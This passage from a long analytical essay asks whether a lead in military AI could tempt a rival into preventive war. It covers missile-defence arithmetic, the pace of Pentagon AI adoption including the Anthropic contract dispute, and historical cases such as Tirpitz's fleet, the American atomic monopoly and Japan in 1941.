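AI could help missile defences predict flight paths and tell warheads from decoys, but nearly everything else about interception depends on hardware. America has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of a hit. If the 30 surviving warheads arrived separately and America fired all 44 interceptors, about 10 warheads would get through. For a 95% chance of stopping all 30, America would need to fire eight interceptors at each, or 240 in total, assuming independent misses. If each warhead came with nine convincing decoys, it would need 2,400.

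Pimpale thinks a workable defence would need thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The factory delays described earlier would therefore slow production. Winter-Levy cited an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. Even at a tenth of that price, it would cost $17.5 billion a year.

The rival could also stop relying on ballistic missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defences. Fearon thinks a state facing near-perfect defences might smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, as traffickers do with drugs. Goldstein and Salib raise the more extreme possibility that a weaker state could hide a large nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threaten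 to detonate it there. If that caused a nuclear winter, the attacker would suffer too, however good its missile defences.

### What the leader would have to know

Suppose an AI system predicts that a strike will destroy 99% of a rival's 600 warheads, leaving six, but there is a one-in-ten chance that decoys have misled the system and the strike will destroy only 70%, leaving 180. On average, about 23 warheads would survive, fewer than the 30 left by a strike that reliably destroys 95%. Yet a president willing to face retaliation from six warheads, or even 30, might refuse a one-in-ten chance of facing 180.

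Small chances of failure also add up. If each of the 600 warheads had an independent 99.9% chance of being destroyed, there would still be a 45% chance that at least one survived. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse in full.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike: V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the cost of the strike itself. If I is negligible, the prize must be worth at least D/9 when the chance of success is 90%, and D/99 when it is 99%. For a president who can't tell 90% from 99%, the required prize is therefore uncertain by a factor of eleven. The paper argues that AGI would remove the threat of a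 second strike, but its argument assumes that AGI brings absolute domination, which is the point in dispute.

Strategists disagree about how much a partly successful first strike is worth. Many academics think a strike would be useless if 10% of the enemy's arsenal still got through, because that would be a catastrophe. American policy has long placed some value on limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that shares this view might attack with less certainty of success, especially if it believed that war was coming anyway.

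The rival needs much less certainty to be afraid than the leader needs to attack. A 50% chance of success would probably be far too low for the leader to attack, but a government with a 50% chance of losing its entire deterrent would be alarmed. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each state fears that the other will strike first.

### How retaliation changes the motive for preventive attack

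A rival that trusts its own deterrent has less reason to fear the leader's future weapons. In the bargaining illustration with a one-year lag, war was worth 5 to the rival now, and it expected only 1 after the shift. If nuclear weapons guaranteed it a future worth 4.5 instead, the leader could avoid war by conceding the stake for a year. Waiting would then be worth 1 for that year plus 0.9 × 4.5 for the future, or 5.05, slightly more than war. China can also strengthen its position without matching American AI, by building more warheads. The Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030, and a strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave about 50.

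The leader's nuclear weapons, which predate its software lead, make an open attack on its data centres very dangerous even in month 6. They offer less protection against sabotage or a cyberattack, because a threat to answer either with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe.

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent might attack first. It might get no warning of better software for analysing existing intelligence, but thousands of new satellites and interceptors would be hard to miss. Pimpale estimates that the leader would take two to five years to build the systems it needed after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Attacking data centres would help the rival only early in that period, because the leader would soon have trained the necessary models. The satellites would remain vulnerable for longer, so the danger of an attack might be greatest while the leader was launching them, years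 after the software lead appeared.

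## How quickly armed forces absorb AI

New satellites and interceptors are of little use until crews have learned to operate them together. The original timeline allowed two to three years for this. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on new military technology at the Pentagon, proposed an explanation for why this lag varies so much between countries. Under his adoption-capacity theory, a state can take up a military innovation only if it has the money to buy or build it and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

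On this theory, an innovation spreads quickly if it is cheap and fits existing habits. If it is expensive but causes little disruption, mainly rich states adopt it. If it is cheap but disruptive, a young and flexible organisation can overtake an older and wealthier one. Few states successfully adopt an innovation that is both expensive and disruptive, so those that do can keep their advantage for decades, while the others look for a substitute, such as an alliance.

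Aircraft carriers were expensive and disruptive. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but that year it also handed its naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939. The American and Japanese navies ran their own aircraft and overtook the British. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union had the money and the naval experts to compete but never built a carrier as capable as the American ones, according to Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book.

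AI software is cheap for armed forces because companies fund most of its development in order to sell it to other customers. How much it disrupts armed forces depends on what they use it for. A staff officer can draft a memo with a chatbot without changing anyone else's job, whereas software that assigns targets changes who gives orders to whom. If Horowitz is right, armed forces should adopt AI for office work within months but take years to reorganise command around it.

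### From a released model to a working unit

Soldiers can't use a new AI model in combat as soon as the public can buy it, because their service first has to find the money and agree terms with the supplier. *Move Fast and Scale*, by Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defence under President Biden, and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, puts the normal American cycle of planning, budgeting and appropriation at two years. When Congress fails to pass a budget on time, stopgap laws largely freeze spending at its previous level. By the time Hicks launched the drone programme described below, the Pentagon had spent a total of nearly five years under such laws since 2011.

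Security approval comes next. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant to bring commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and officials expected ChatGPT, Grok and Claude to follow soon (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In June, OpenAI promised ChatGPT for early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), and was approved only for unclassified work.

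ChatGPT took almost nine months to get from an official promise to an unclassified military portal, longer than the three to seven months by which American models lead Chinese ones. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. That may be realistic for an updated model from a supplier that has already passed the tests. If so, most of the nine-month delay will not recur for such updates.

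A model also needs military data, which different offices often hold in separate systems. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) lists common reasons AI projects fail. The data may be poor, or available when engineers build the model but not when soldiers use it. The model may never leave the laboratory, or it may be poorly connected to the systems troops rely on. Grossman and Goldman think the shortage of good data is a fundamental limit in fields such as warfare, and a more capable general model would not remove it.

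The armed forces then have to test the system, write procedures for it, train people and persuade commanders to stake lives on it. In the Second World War, the rules and lines of communication that grew up around radar helped British air defence as much as radar itself did. One simple rule for plotting a fighter's course raised the interception rate to about 90% when controllers knew the bomber's altitude.

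AI could greatly speed up some of this work. It can draft security paperwork, clean data, write the code that connects old systems, generate test scenarios and tutor soldiers. But legislators still have to approve budgets, and brigades still have to practise together in the field. As an invented example, suppose absorption takes 48 months: 12 to get the money, six each for security approval, data and testing, and 18 for training and reorganisation. If AI makes the approval, data and testing work four times as fast, those 18 months shrink to 4.5, but the total falls only to 34.5. To get much below that, the government would have to find money faster or change how it trains its forces. In any similar case, funding, training and reorganisation would limit how quickly the armed forces could absorb AI.

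### Chatbots and the Anthropic dispute

Once models were available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal, office use spread as fast as adoption-capacity theory suggests. The portal had 1.5 million users by June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that a senior official said in September that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week. That is up to two-thirds of the intended users, nine months after the launch. But officials mention uses such as drafting reports to Congress and filling in travel forms, which save time without making weapons more effective.

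The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to identify objects in drone video, and analysts in the Middle East were using its software by December. Spreading it across the major commands took years longer. A rival that judged American progress by the first unit to use a system would badly overestimate what the whole force could do.

Suppliers can also refuse the military's terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology of the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful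 use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Both sides make serious arguments about military reliability. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a restricted model might shut down during an operation. The appeals court in Washington accepted his argument on 25 September and upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

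A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, as Huamani reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court will probably agree.

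The dispute has kept one of the strongest American models off GenAI.mil. The damage to American military power is probably limited for now, because OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A similar dispute would matter much more if one company held the whole software lead. The government might then have to choose between accepting the company's limits, trying to compel it, and leaving its best software unused, and a foreign rival would find it hard to predict which it would choose.

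### Replicator and later drone orders

The Replicator programme is a test of how quickly the American armed forces can adopt cheap hardware with modern software. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced it on 28 August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years and so offset China's advantage in numbers. By August 2025 the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract, so some of the shortfall was a delay in delivery.

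The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. At that rate, Ukraine used about as many drones in one to three days as Replicator fielded in two years. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Replicator bought several types that were more capable, including an undersea vehicle, and American forces would need longer ranges in the Pacific.

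The Pentagon did remove one familiar source of delay, and doing so required no AI. It normally identifies a military need, validates it and selects a system in sequence, which can take one to two years. Hicks and Sherman write that officials working on Replicator did these steps in parallel and had chosen the first systems before Christmas 2023, less than four months after the announcement. They settled the matter together on a secure call instead of passing a memo from office to office.

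Funding was harder to speed up. Horowitz, who helped to drive Replicator from inside the Pentagon, told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that moving 0.05% of the defence budget took more than 40 briefings to Congress. The Pentagon asked to transfer $300 million for 2023 and received another $200 million for 2024. The defence secretary set out Replicator's second phase, for defence against small drones, in September 2024, but the Pentagon did not announce its first purchase until more than 15 months later.

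Chinese state television broadcast a segment about the Replicator drone programme within days of Hicks's speech. China could therefore see an effort to shift the military balance about two years before it changed much, which is a small-scale version of what worries people about AI. But the programme was too small to make war tempting, and China had time to prepare a response.

Replicator's supporters say its main achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys equipment. Later orders give that claim some support. By November 2025 American forces in the Middle East had a squadron of LUCAS drones, which are cheap one-way attack aircraft. The Pentagon then announced Drone Dominance, a programme of about $1 billion to buy tens of thousands of small attack drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. If manufacturers meet those targets, American units will have to learn to use the drones at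 a scale Replicator never reached.

Larger weapons still take a long time to field. The Pentagon plans to spend over $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapon programmes. In a 2026 audit, the GAO, Congress's auditing office, says the Pentagon struggled to carry out earlier reforms meant to speed up delivery, which left slow, step-by-step development in place. The department began another set of reforms in November 2025. A rival trying to judge how long the leader will take to absorb AI would probably learn more from the audits than from the reform plans, since the Pentagon has announced many such plans before.

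### Updating software under fire

Ukraine has absorbed AI much faster. Radio jamming can cut the link between a small attack drone and its pilot just before impact. One answer is software that takes over at the end of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the video image while the link still works, and the software tracks that patch of pixels from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it.

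Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, gave Schneider figures he had gathered from drone operators and from developers of such software. An elite pilot might hit with 70–75% of attacks and an average one with 15–20%. With AI guidance, the hit rate rose above 80% after about 30 minutes of training. If those figures are right, an average unit could get at least four times as many hits with the same number of drones. Developers and their customers have reasons to quote their best results, and Russian countermeasures will reduce the hit rate. But even a smaller gain would be large for a change made mostly in software.

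The software relies on pixel tracking, which Grossman and Goldman note has been used in expensive weapons since the 1970s. Ukraine's achievement was to put it in cheap drones and get them to the front in large numbers. Grossman and Goldman conclude that a good enough model in service is often worth more than the latest one, and point out that smaller specialised models found some of the same security flaws as Mythos. If they are right, a lead at the frontier of AI may matter less in war than most writers on decisive advantage assume.

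Ukrainian drone makers deal directly with front-line units and often change their software within weeks, because Russian jamming changes about as fast. They learn from each attack what worked. Peacetime forces don't get this daily test and are less tolerant of failure. Joshi gives other reasons Western countries could not simply copy Ukraine: they have stricter safety and technical standards, can't rely as freely on Chinese components, and have not mobilised their software industries for war. These constraints are partly the result of government choices, which could change if a government were frightened enough.

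### How a follower could field more power

Horowitz worries that American companies will lead in AI while their government is slow to use it, and that China may reach the same level later "but adopt the upside faster". Far less public evidence exists about Chinese adoption than about American adoption. In 2025 Chinese military units published tenders for systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but a tender is weak evidence that soldiers can use the resulting system. The CNAS assessment cited earlier found that the Chinese armed forces had not yet deployed such models widely.

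China has some advantages in absorbing AI. A Chinese company could hardly refuse the armed forces' terms and then sue the defence ministry. Hicks and Sherman also acknowledge that the Chinese firm DJI had a near-monopoly on the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts. China could therefore put new software into cheap hardware without first having to build a drone industry, which America is now trying to do.

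China's obstacles to absorbing AI are mainly organisational. It has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have no recent combat data of their own and few officers who have commanded under fire. For about a decade, official military media have complained of "five incapables", meaning commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Such officers might welcome AI advice but would struggle to notice when it was wrong. Since 2023 Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers, including two former defence ministers, which probably discourages those who remain from taking risks with new systems.

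If China absorbs AI faster in spite of this, its forces could use better software than American forces even while its best models are behind. Suppose American forces take 24 months to put a new model into general use, Chinese forces take 12, and Chinese models are seven months behind. Chinese units would be using software as good as the best American models of 19 months ago. American units would be using the best of 24 months ago, which would put them five months behind. This happens whenever the time China saves in absorption is longer than its lag in software, and with the present software gap, it would not need to be much faster.

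A follower that absorbs AI faster than the software leader would have less motive for preventive attack, because it could expect to keep up or even gain. The leader might then be the one to fear the future, because its rival would be making better use of older models. The advantage of fast absorption would disappear if the software gap widened to several years, or if useful military AI needed so many chips that China could not run it at scale.

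### Whether war or better AI would remove the delay

Some people expect much more capable AI to solve the absorption problem. It might give every soldier a private tutor, find the rules that cause the most delay and rehearse a new method of fighting thousands of times in simulation. Uncrewed machines need no crew training, and once one machine has learned a skill, the developer can install that skill in all the others. A force made up largely of autonomous weapons might therefore absorb new software about as fast as technicians could load it.

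This is a strong argument, but it assumes that governments would hand over the decisions. The Anthropic dispute began partly because the company, a leading developer, did not think its own product reliable enough to control weapons. People and machines in a mixed force would still have to train together. Better advice alone might not achieve much either, since the Pentagon already receives plenty. One panel on military purchasing made 93 recommendations in 2019. Hicks recalls that at a 2022 meeting with officers and companies, she heard only well-known problems that nobody had fixed.

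Fear may speed up adoption more than advice does. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* gives Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example of how a crisis can sharply change the pace of adoption. An American example is the MRAP, an armoured vehicle that protected troops from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Defense Secretary Robert Gates recalled that no senior official supported his crash programme to buy thousands of them, but he made it the department's top priority, and the armed forces eventually fielded tens of thousands. Casualties were about 75% lower than in the vehicles they replaced. But the MRAP used proven technology and had an almost unlimited budget, and a driver could learn to use it without the army changing how it fought.

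American conduct in 2025 and 2026 shows how long adoption takes when Congress argues over small sums, companies can refuse terms and few officials think the country's survival is at stake, so it sets no firm lower limit on the lag. A rival deciding whether to attack has to estimate how fast the leader would adopt AI in an emergency, because an attack would create one. If the rival bombed a few data centres because it expected the leader's forces to need years to learn to use AI, the leader might suspend its purchasing rules, redirect its factories and send unfinished systems to units willing to try them.

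## Two build-ups under threat: the German fleet and the American atomic bomb

Germany and the United States each took years to secure a military advantage after revealing it. In 1898 Germany adopted a plan for a battle fleet that would take about two decades to build, although Britain, which had the world's strongest navy, was only a short voyage away. When the United States revealed the atomic bomb in August 1945, it had hardly any more to drop and needed several years to build an arsenal. Britain did not attack the German fleet before 1914, and the Soviet Union did not attack the United States. Their reasons differed, and only some of them would apply to a rival that feared another country's AI.

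### Tirpitz's danger zone

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took over the Imperial Naval Office in 1897. Germany's first Navy Law, in 1898, provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Germany could not hope to win by raiding British trade with cruisers because Britain was too far ahead in overseas bases and ships, according to a February 1900 draft memo from Tirpitz's office reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Risk Fleet”*. Tirpitz wanted a battle fleet in the North Sea that Britain would be afraid to fight even if it expected to win.

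As the plan developed, it called for building three large ships a year, each serving for 20 years, which would give Germany a permanent fleet of 60. Tirpitz thought an attacker needed to be 50 percent stronger than the defender, so Britain would need 90 ships close to home. But Britain also had an empire to guard, and if it kept a third of its 90 ships overseas, it would have only 60 to send against Germany's 60.

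Tirpitz also counted on France and Russia. Under the "square law" that theorists later applied to gunnery battles, a British fleet of 90 ships that destroyed a German fleet of 60 equally good ships would have about 67 left (√(90² − 60²)). If France and Russia had 80 between them, Britain would lose control of the sea despite winning the battle. Tirpitz expected that prospect to deter Britain.

A half-built fleet would alarm Britain without deterring it, and Tirpitz called the years until completion the danger zone. This period lasted longer than he had hoped. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete. Germany could build dreadnoughts too, but the new ships were too big for the Kiel Canal, its protected route between the Baltic and the North Sea. In 1909, 11 years after the first naval law, Tirpitz still put the end of the danger zone five or six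 years away, when Germany would have widened the canal and fortified the island of Heligoland. A window of vulnerability can therefore grow longer while a state is in it, because its opponent is also building.

### The fear of another Copenhagen

Germans knew of a precedent for an attack in this interval. In 1807 Britain feared that Napoleon would seize the fleet of neutral Denmark, so it bombarded Copenhagen and took the ships. Steinberg's *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966) examines the German belief that Britain would do the same to Germany.

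Sir John Fisher, who became the Royal Navy's professional head in October 1904, did much to encourage that belief. That autumn he suggested to King Edward VII that British ships go to Kiel and seize the German fleet. The king reportedly told him he must be mad. Newspapers with links to Fisher recommended destroying the German fleet while it was small. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior navy minister, said publicly that the navy would strike before the enemy could read in the newspapers that war had begun.

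German leaders took this seriously. On Christmas Eve 1904 the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the British ambassador that many Germans expected an attack, and the kaiser ordered discreet preparations for one in the spring. His staffs' only plan was to occupy neutral Denmark and block the straits into the Baltic. He overruled the army's chief of staff to get troops for it.

Fisher was probably bluffing. The Admiralty's records contain no study of a raid on Kiel, and the only account of his conversation with the king comes from a journalist he had recently met and told about it. He would hardly have done that if he were planning a surprise attack. He seems to have wanted to frighten Germany out of starting a war, and he may have had some success. When Germany gave way in a dispute over Morocco in 1906, the kaiser cited the state of his navy as one reason. But Fisher's threats also led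 Germany to plan an invasion of Denmark in response to a British attack, though nobody in London was preparing one.

### Why Britain built ships instead

Britain could foresee the German build-up, because the Navy Laws publicly set the number of ships and anyone could count hulls in the shipyards. It could also imagine a decisive defeat, since it imported most of its food by sea. It is less clear whether an attack would have worked. When Britain attacked Copenhagen in 1807, most of the Danish army was away, whereas Kiel lay beyond narrow straits and Europe's strongest army defended it. Even a fully successful raid would have left the shipyards intact, and they could have replaced the lost ships in a few years. Germany could meanwhile have taken revenge on France.

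Preferring war to waiting was the condition Britain most clearly failed to meet, because it could afford to win the building race. After a scare in 1909 about the pace of German construction, the British government ordered eight dreadnoughts in one year, twice Germany's annual number. Its naval spending rose from about £32 million in 1908 to more than £50 million in 1914. Germany's central government had weaker powers to tax and a much larger army to pay for. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany. This would have held the German fleet to 62.5% of Britain's, slightly less than the two-thirds Tirpitz wanted.

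Diplomacy probably hurt the plan even more. Tirpitz had expected Britain to keep many ships overseas, and he had expected the French and Russian navies to threaten whatever British ships survived a battle with Germany. *Tirpitz Plan*, an encyclopedia article, explains that an alliance with Japan in 1902 allowed Britain to bring battleships home from China, and that Japan then destroyed most of the Russian fleet. Britain also settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904, and by 1905 the two countries were on friendly terms.

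### An atomic monopoly with few bombs

The American atomic arsenal started from almost nothing, and its size in the early years is still uncertain. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard collection of historical statistics, gives higher numbers than the totals the government later declassified. The government released its early totals in 1993, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013).

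| Year | Gartner's figure | Declassified total |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 2 |
| 1946 | 11 | 9 |
| 1947 | 32 | 13 |
| 1948 | 110 | 50 |
| 1949 | 235 | 170 |
| 1950 | 369 | 299 |

The air force could have used fewer bombs than even the lower totals. In April 1947 the country probably had parts for seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. Putting one together took 39 people more than two days. Until 1948 only about 30 B-29 bombers, all based in New Mexico, could carry an atomic bomb. When Truman sent B-29s to Britain during the Berlin crisis that year, none of them could. By June 1950 America had more than 260 aircraft that could carry one.

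According to Norris, Cochran and Arkin, production of the first mass-produced atomic bomb began in March 1949. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August. America's monopoly had lasted four years, and mass production had started only five months before the monopoly ended.

American planners were also not sure that the bomb would be decisive. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a secret 1949 military study of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The study estimated that the attack would destroy 30–40% of Soviet industry but might strengthen the population's will to fight.

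### What the Soviet Union did

Everyone knew that America had atomic bombs, but only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew how many. Even Senator Brien McMahon, who had written much of the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, 50 or 500 (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Secrecy probably helped America, because it hid how weak the arsenal was.

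Stalin set up an emergency atomic programme two weeks after Hiroshima. In public he played down the bomb, saying in 1946 that it could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, attributes his scientists' rapid progress to their own hard work, spies such as Klaus Fuchs, and the Americans' published description of their methods. The Soviet government rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as a way to obstruct its own programme.

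The monopoly did not make Stalin especially cautious. He blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, although his forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied it. But he had no workable way to attack the American bomb programme. Even in 1950, Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions. The case is weak evidence that a rival will choose to wait, because Stalin had little choice. He could also expect to have his own bomb within a few years.

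The Soviet army could reach Western Europe, however. *Stuck Onshore* (2024), a study of why America failed to hand Europe's defence over to its allies early in the Cold War, argues that a great power will be tempted to attack a weaker neighbour that is rearming with a distant sponsor's help. If so, a rival that cannot safely strike the leader may strike an ally that the leader depends on. Taiwan is the obvious candidate in the case of AI, because of its chip plants.

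### America's temptation to strike first

During the atomic monopoly, the leading state, the United States, had both a motive for preventive war and some means of waging one. It could try to defeat the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb.

Gentile found that preventive war was never official policy but had a good deal of support in the armed forces. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini urged the United States to redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those paragraphs when they sent the report to Truman, to make sure he considered them. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, had gone further, arguing that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force intended to destroy the United States. If governments applied that rule to AI, building a large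 enough data centre could count as an act of war.

In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his post. Truman later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

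The United States held back partly for moral reasons, since many Americans thought their country should never strike first. Its small arsenal and the Soviet army's ability to overrun much of Western Europe were also obstacles. Truman's government also did not know that its monopoly was about to end, because in 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953.

The Soviet test prompted a review of American strategy. A team under the official Paul Nitze wrote the resulting paper, NSC-68, between February and April 1950, according to the chapter of that name in *America’s Cold Warrior*, a book about Nitze. The team rejected preventive war and called for a rapid military build-up. It feared that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs, enough for a devastating surprise attack.

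The best evidence on what followed comes from a 1988 article by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, which is a main source for Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999). American defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, or from 4.6% to 12.8% of national output. American policy followed the military balance quite closely. In 1950 and 1951, when officials thought the country was weak, they avoided risks in Berlin, Korea and Indochina. From 1952 they were more confident and adopted much tougher plans. For example, they now planned to fight a general war if the Soviets attacked Berlin, which they had not planned to do before. Soviet policy became more cautious at about the same time.

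American belligerence peaked several years after the country lost its nuclear monopoly, when the weapons were in service and officials could see American superiority beginning to fade. In September 1953 President Eisenhower spoke privately about starting a war at the best moment. In June 1954 the Joint Chiefs wanted to press demands on the Soviet Union while America still had atomic superiority. But Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war at the end of that year.

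Van Evera counts the absence of an American preventive war against the Soviet Union as a failed prediction for the theory that windows cause war. He explains that American leaders thought a war would be very costly and that their allies would disapprove. They expected the Soviet Union to draw level but not to overtake them, and Soviet policy softened after Stalin died in 1953. America also had too few atomic bombs to be confident of a quick victory while it was the only country that had them. By 1953 it had more than a thousand, but the Soviet Union could then retaliate, at least against American allies. A leader in AI could face the same timing problem if a rival's models caught up before the leader's weapons were ready.

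### Do states jump through windows?

Van Evera nevertheless thinks that windows are a potent cause of war and that nine or ten major wars since ancient Greece might not have begun without them. In his account, a window tempts the declining state to attack. It also hurries diplomacy, because the declining state loses some bargaining power with each month of talks. The rising state has reason to hide its grievances and aims, so the two sides never discuss their disagreements.

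Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is probably his best case, and it resembles the AI problem more closely than either of the build-ups described above. America began a huge naval expansion after Germany defeated France in 1940, but most of the new ships would not be ready for years. Japanese planners believed they had a chance of winning if their navy was at least half the size of America's. They expected the ratio to fall from 70% in late 1941 to 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. Japan could not outbuild the United States, which had 900,000 tons of warships under construction to Japan's 320,000. Then in July 1941 America cut off Japan's oil, which would leave the Japanese navy unable to sail within about two years. Many Japanese leaders also thought that America would eventually attack them. Japan attacked in December, about a year and a half into the American build-up.

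The attack was a disaster for Japan because it united Americans behind a war that Japan could not win. Van Evera thinks this outcome is typical. In his view, real windows are rare and usually small, but governments often imagine large ones and ruin themselves by acting on them. If he is right, a government might try a preventive attack on AI facilities even if the attack would fail.

Richard Ned Lebow, another political scientist, argues in *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984) that states seldom attack when they have such an opportunity. He and Van Evera disagree less than this suggests. In an earlier book, Lebow had found that fear of decline helped to motivate several governments that provoked dangerous crises. Van Evera concludes from the American case that a moderate window can lead a state to risk war without leading it to start one.

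Van Evera and Lebow also approach the problem differently. Van Evera mostly begins with wars and looks for windows in the arguments of the people who started them. He acknowledges that he did not test whether wars are more common when windows are larger, because collecting the data would take a massive effort. Windows could help cause most wars and still rarely lead to one. For example, if they helped cause nine of 12 wars, but there had been 180 windows in all, only 5% of them would have led to war. Someone worried about AI needs to know how often a window leads to an attack, which is closer to Lebow's question, but nobody has a reliable count of the windows that passed without one.

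Some of those windows were large. In 1933 Britain and France together spent twice as much on arms as Germany, and by 1935 Germany had passed them. Britain and France did not attack while they were ahead, partly because Hitler was promising peace. His propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later said that France should have attacked, but that Germany had got "through the danger zone". Germany had passed up an opportunity in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan and could hardly have helped France. Some German leaders wanted war then, but the kaiser, Bülow and Tirpitz resisted. In 1914 Germany's chances were worse, but its leaders took the risk because they expected the odds to be worse still by 1917. This fits the prediction from bargaining theory that a declining state will act near the last moment when war could still work, even if an earlier moment was better.

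Japan could not catch up, expected to be helpless within two or three years, and thought war would come anyway. Britain before 1914, by contrast, could outbuild its challenger, and the United States in 1953 expected to end up roughly equal to the Soviet Union. A rival of the leader in AI would be most dangerous in a position like Japan's, for instance if it could not get enough chips to compete and believed the leader would eventually use its power against it.

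### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison works well for hardware, because all three build-ups take years, but AI software can change much faster. Britain had 16 years to respond to the Navy Laws and could spend months arguing over the 1909 programme without losing its naval lead. The Soviet Union needed four years to end the atomic monopoly. A rival that trails by three to seven months in AI may catch up before its government agrees on a response. But if the leader's progress suddenly accelerated, the rival might have no time to try the slow, peaceful responses that Britain chose.

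The three cases also differ in what outsiders can see. They could count Tirpitz's ships but had to guess his intentions. They could see what one atomic bomb did but not how many America had. With AI, data centres are easy to see, but the strongest models may be hidden. Theft may also be more valuable with AI. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union valuable information, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

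The German government owned its battleships, so it could have slowed its shipbuilding. It discussed doing so with Britain in 1912, but the talks failed because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return. Truman's government could hide the size of its arsenal because an American law put bomb production entirely in government hands. A government leading in AI would find it harder to conceal a weak military position than America did in 1947, because its companies advertise their progress.

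The largest difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Britain and Germany had none, and America's monopoly lasted until 1949. Both arsenals give China reasons to wait, but China could also hit targets on American soil. Stalin's Soviet Union could not do so in the 1940s, which kept it from attacking the bomb programme. Whether China would be as patient as Britain was depends largely on whether it can expect to catch up. If a chip shortage ended that hope, fear of American retaliation would be the main remaining restraint.

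## Attacks on nuclear programmes

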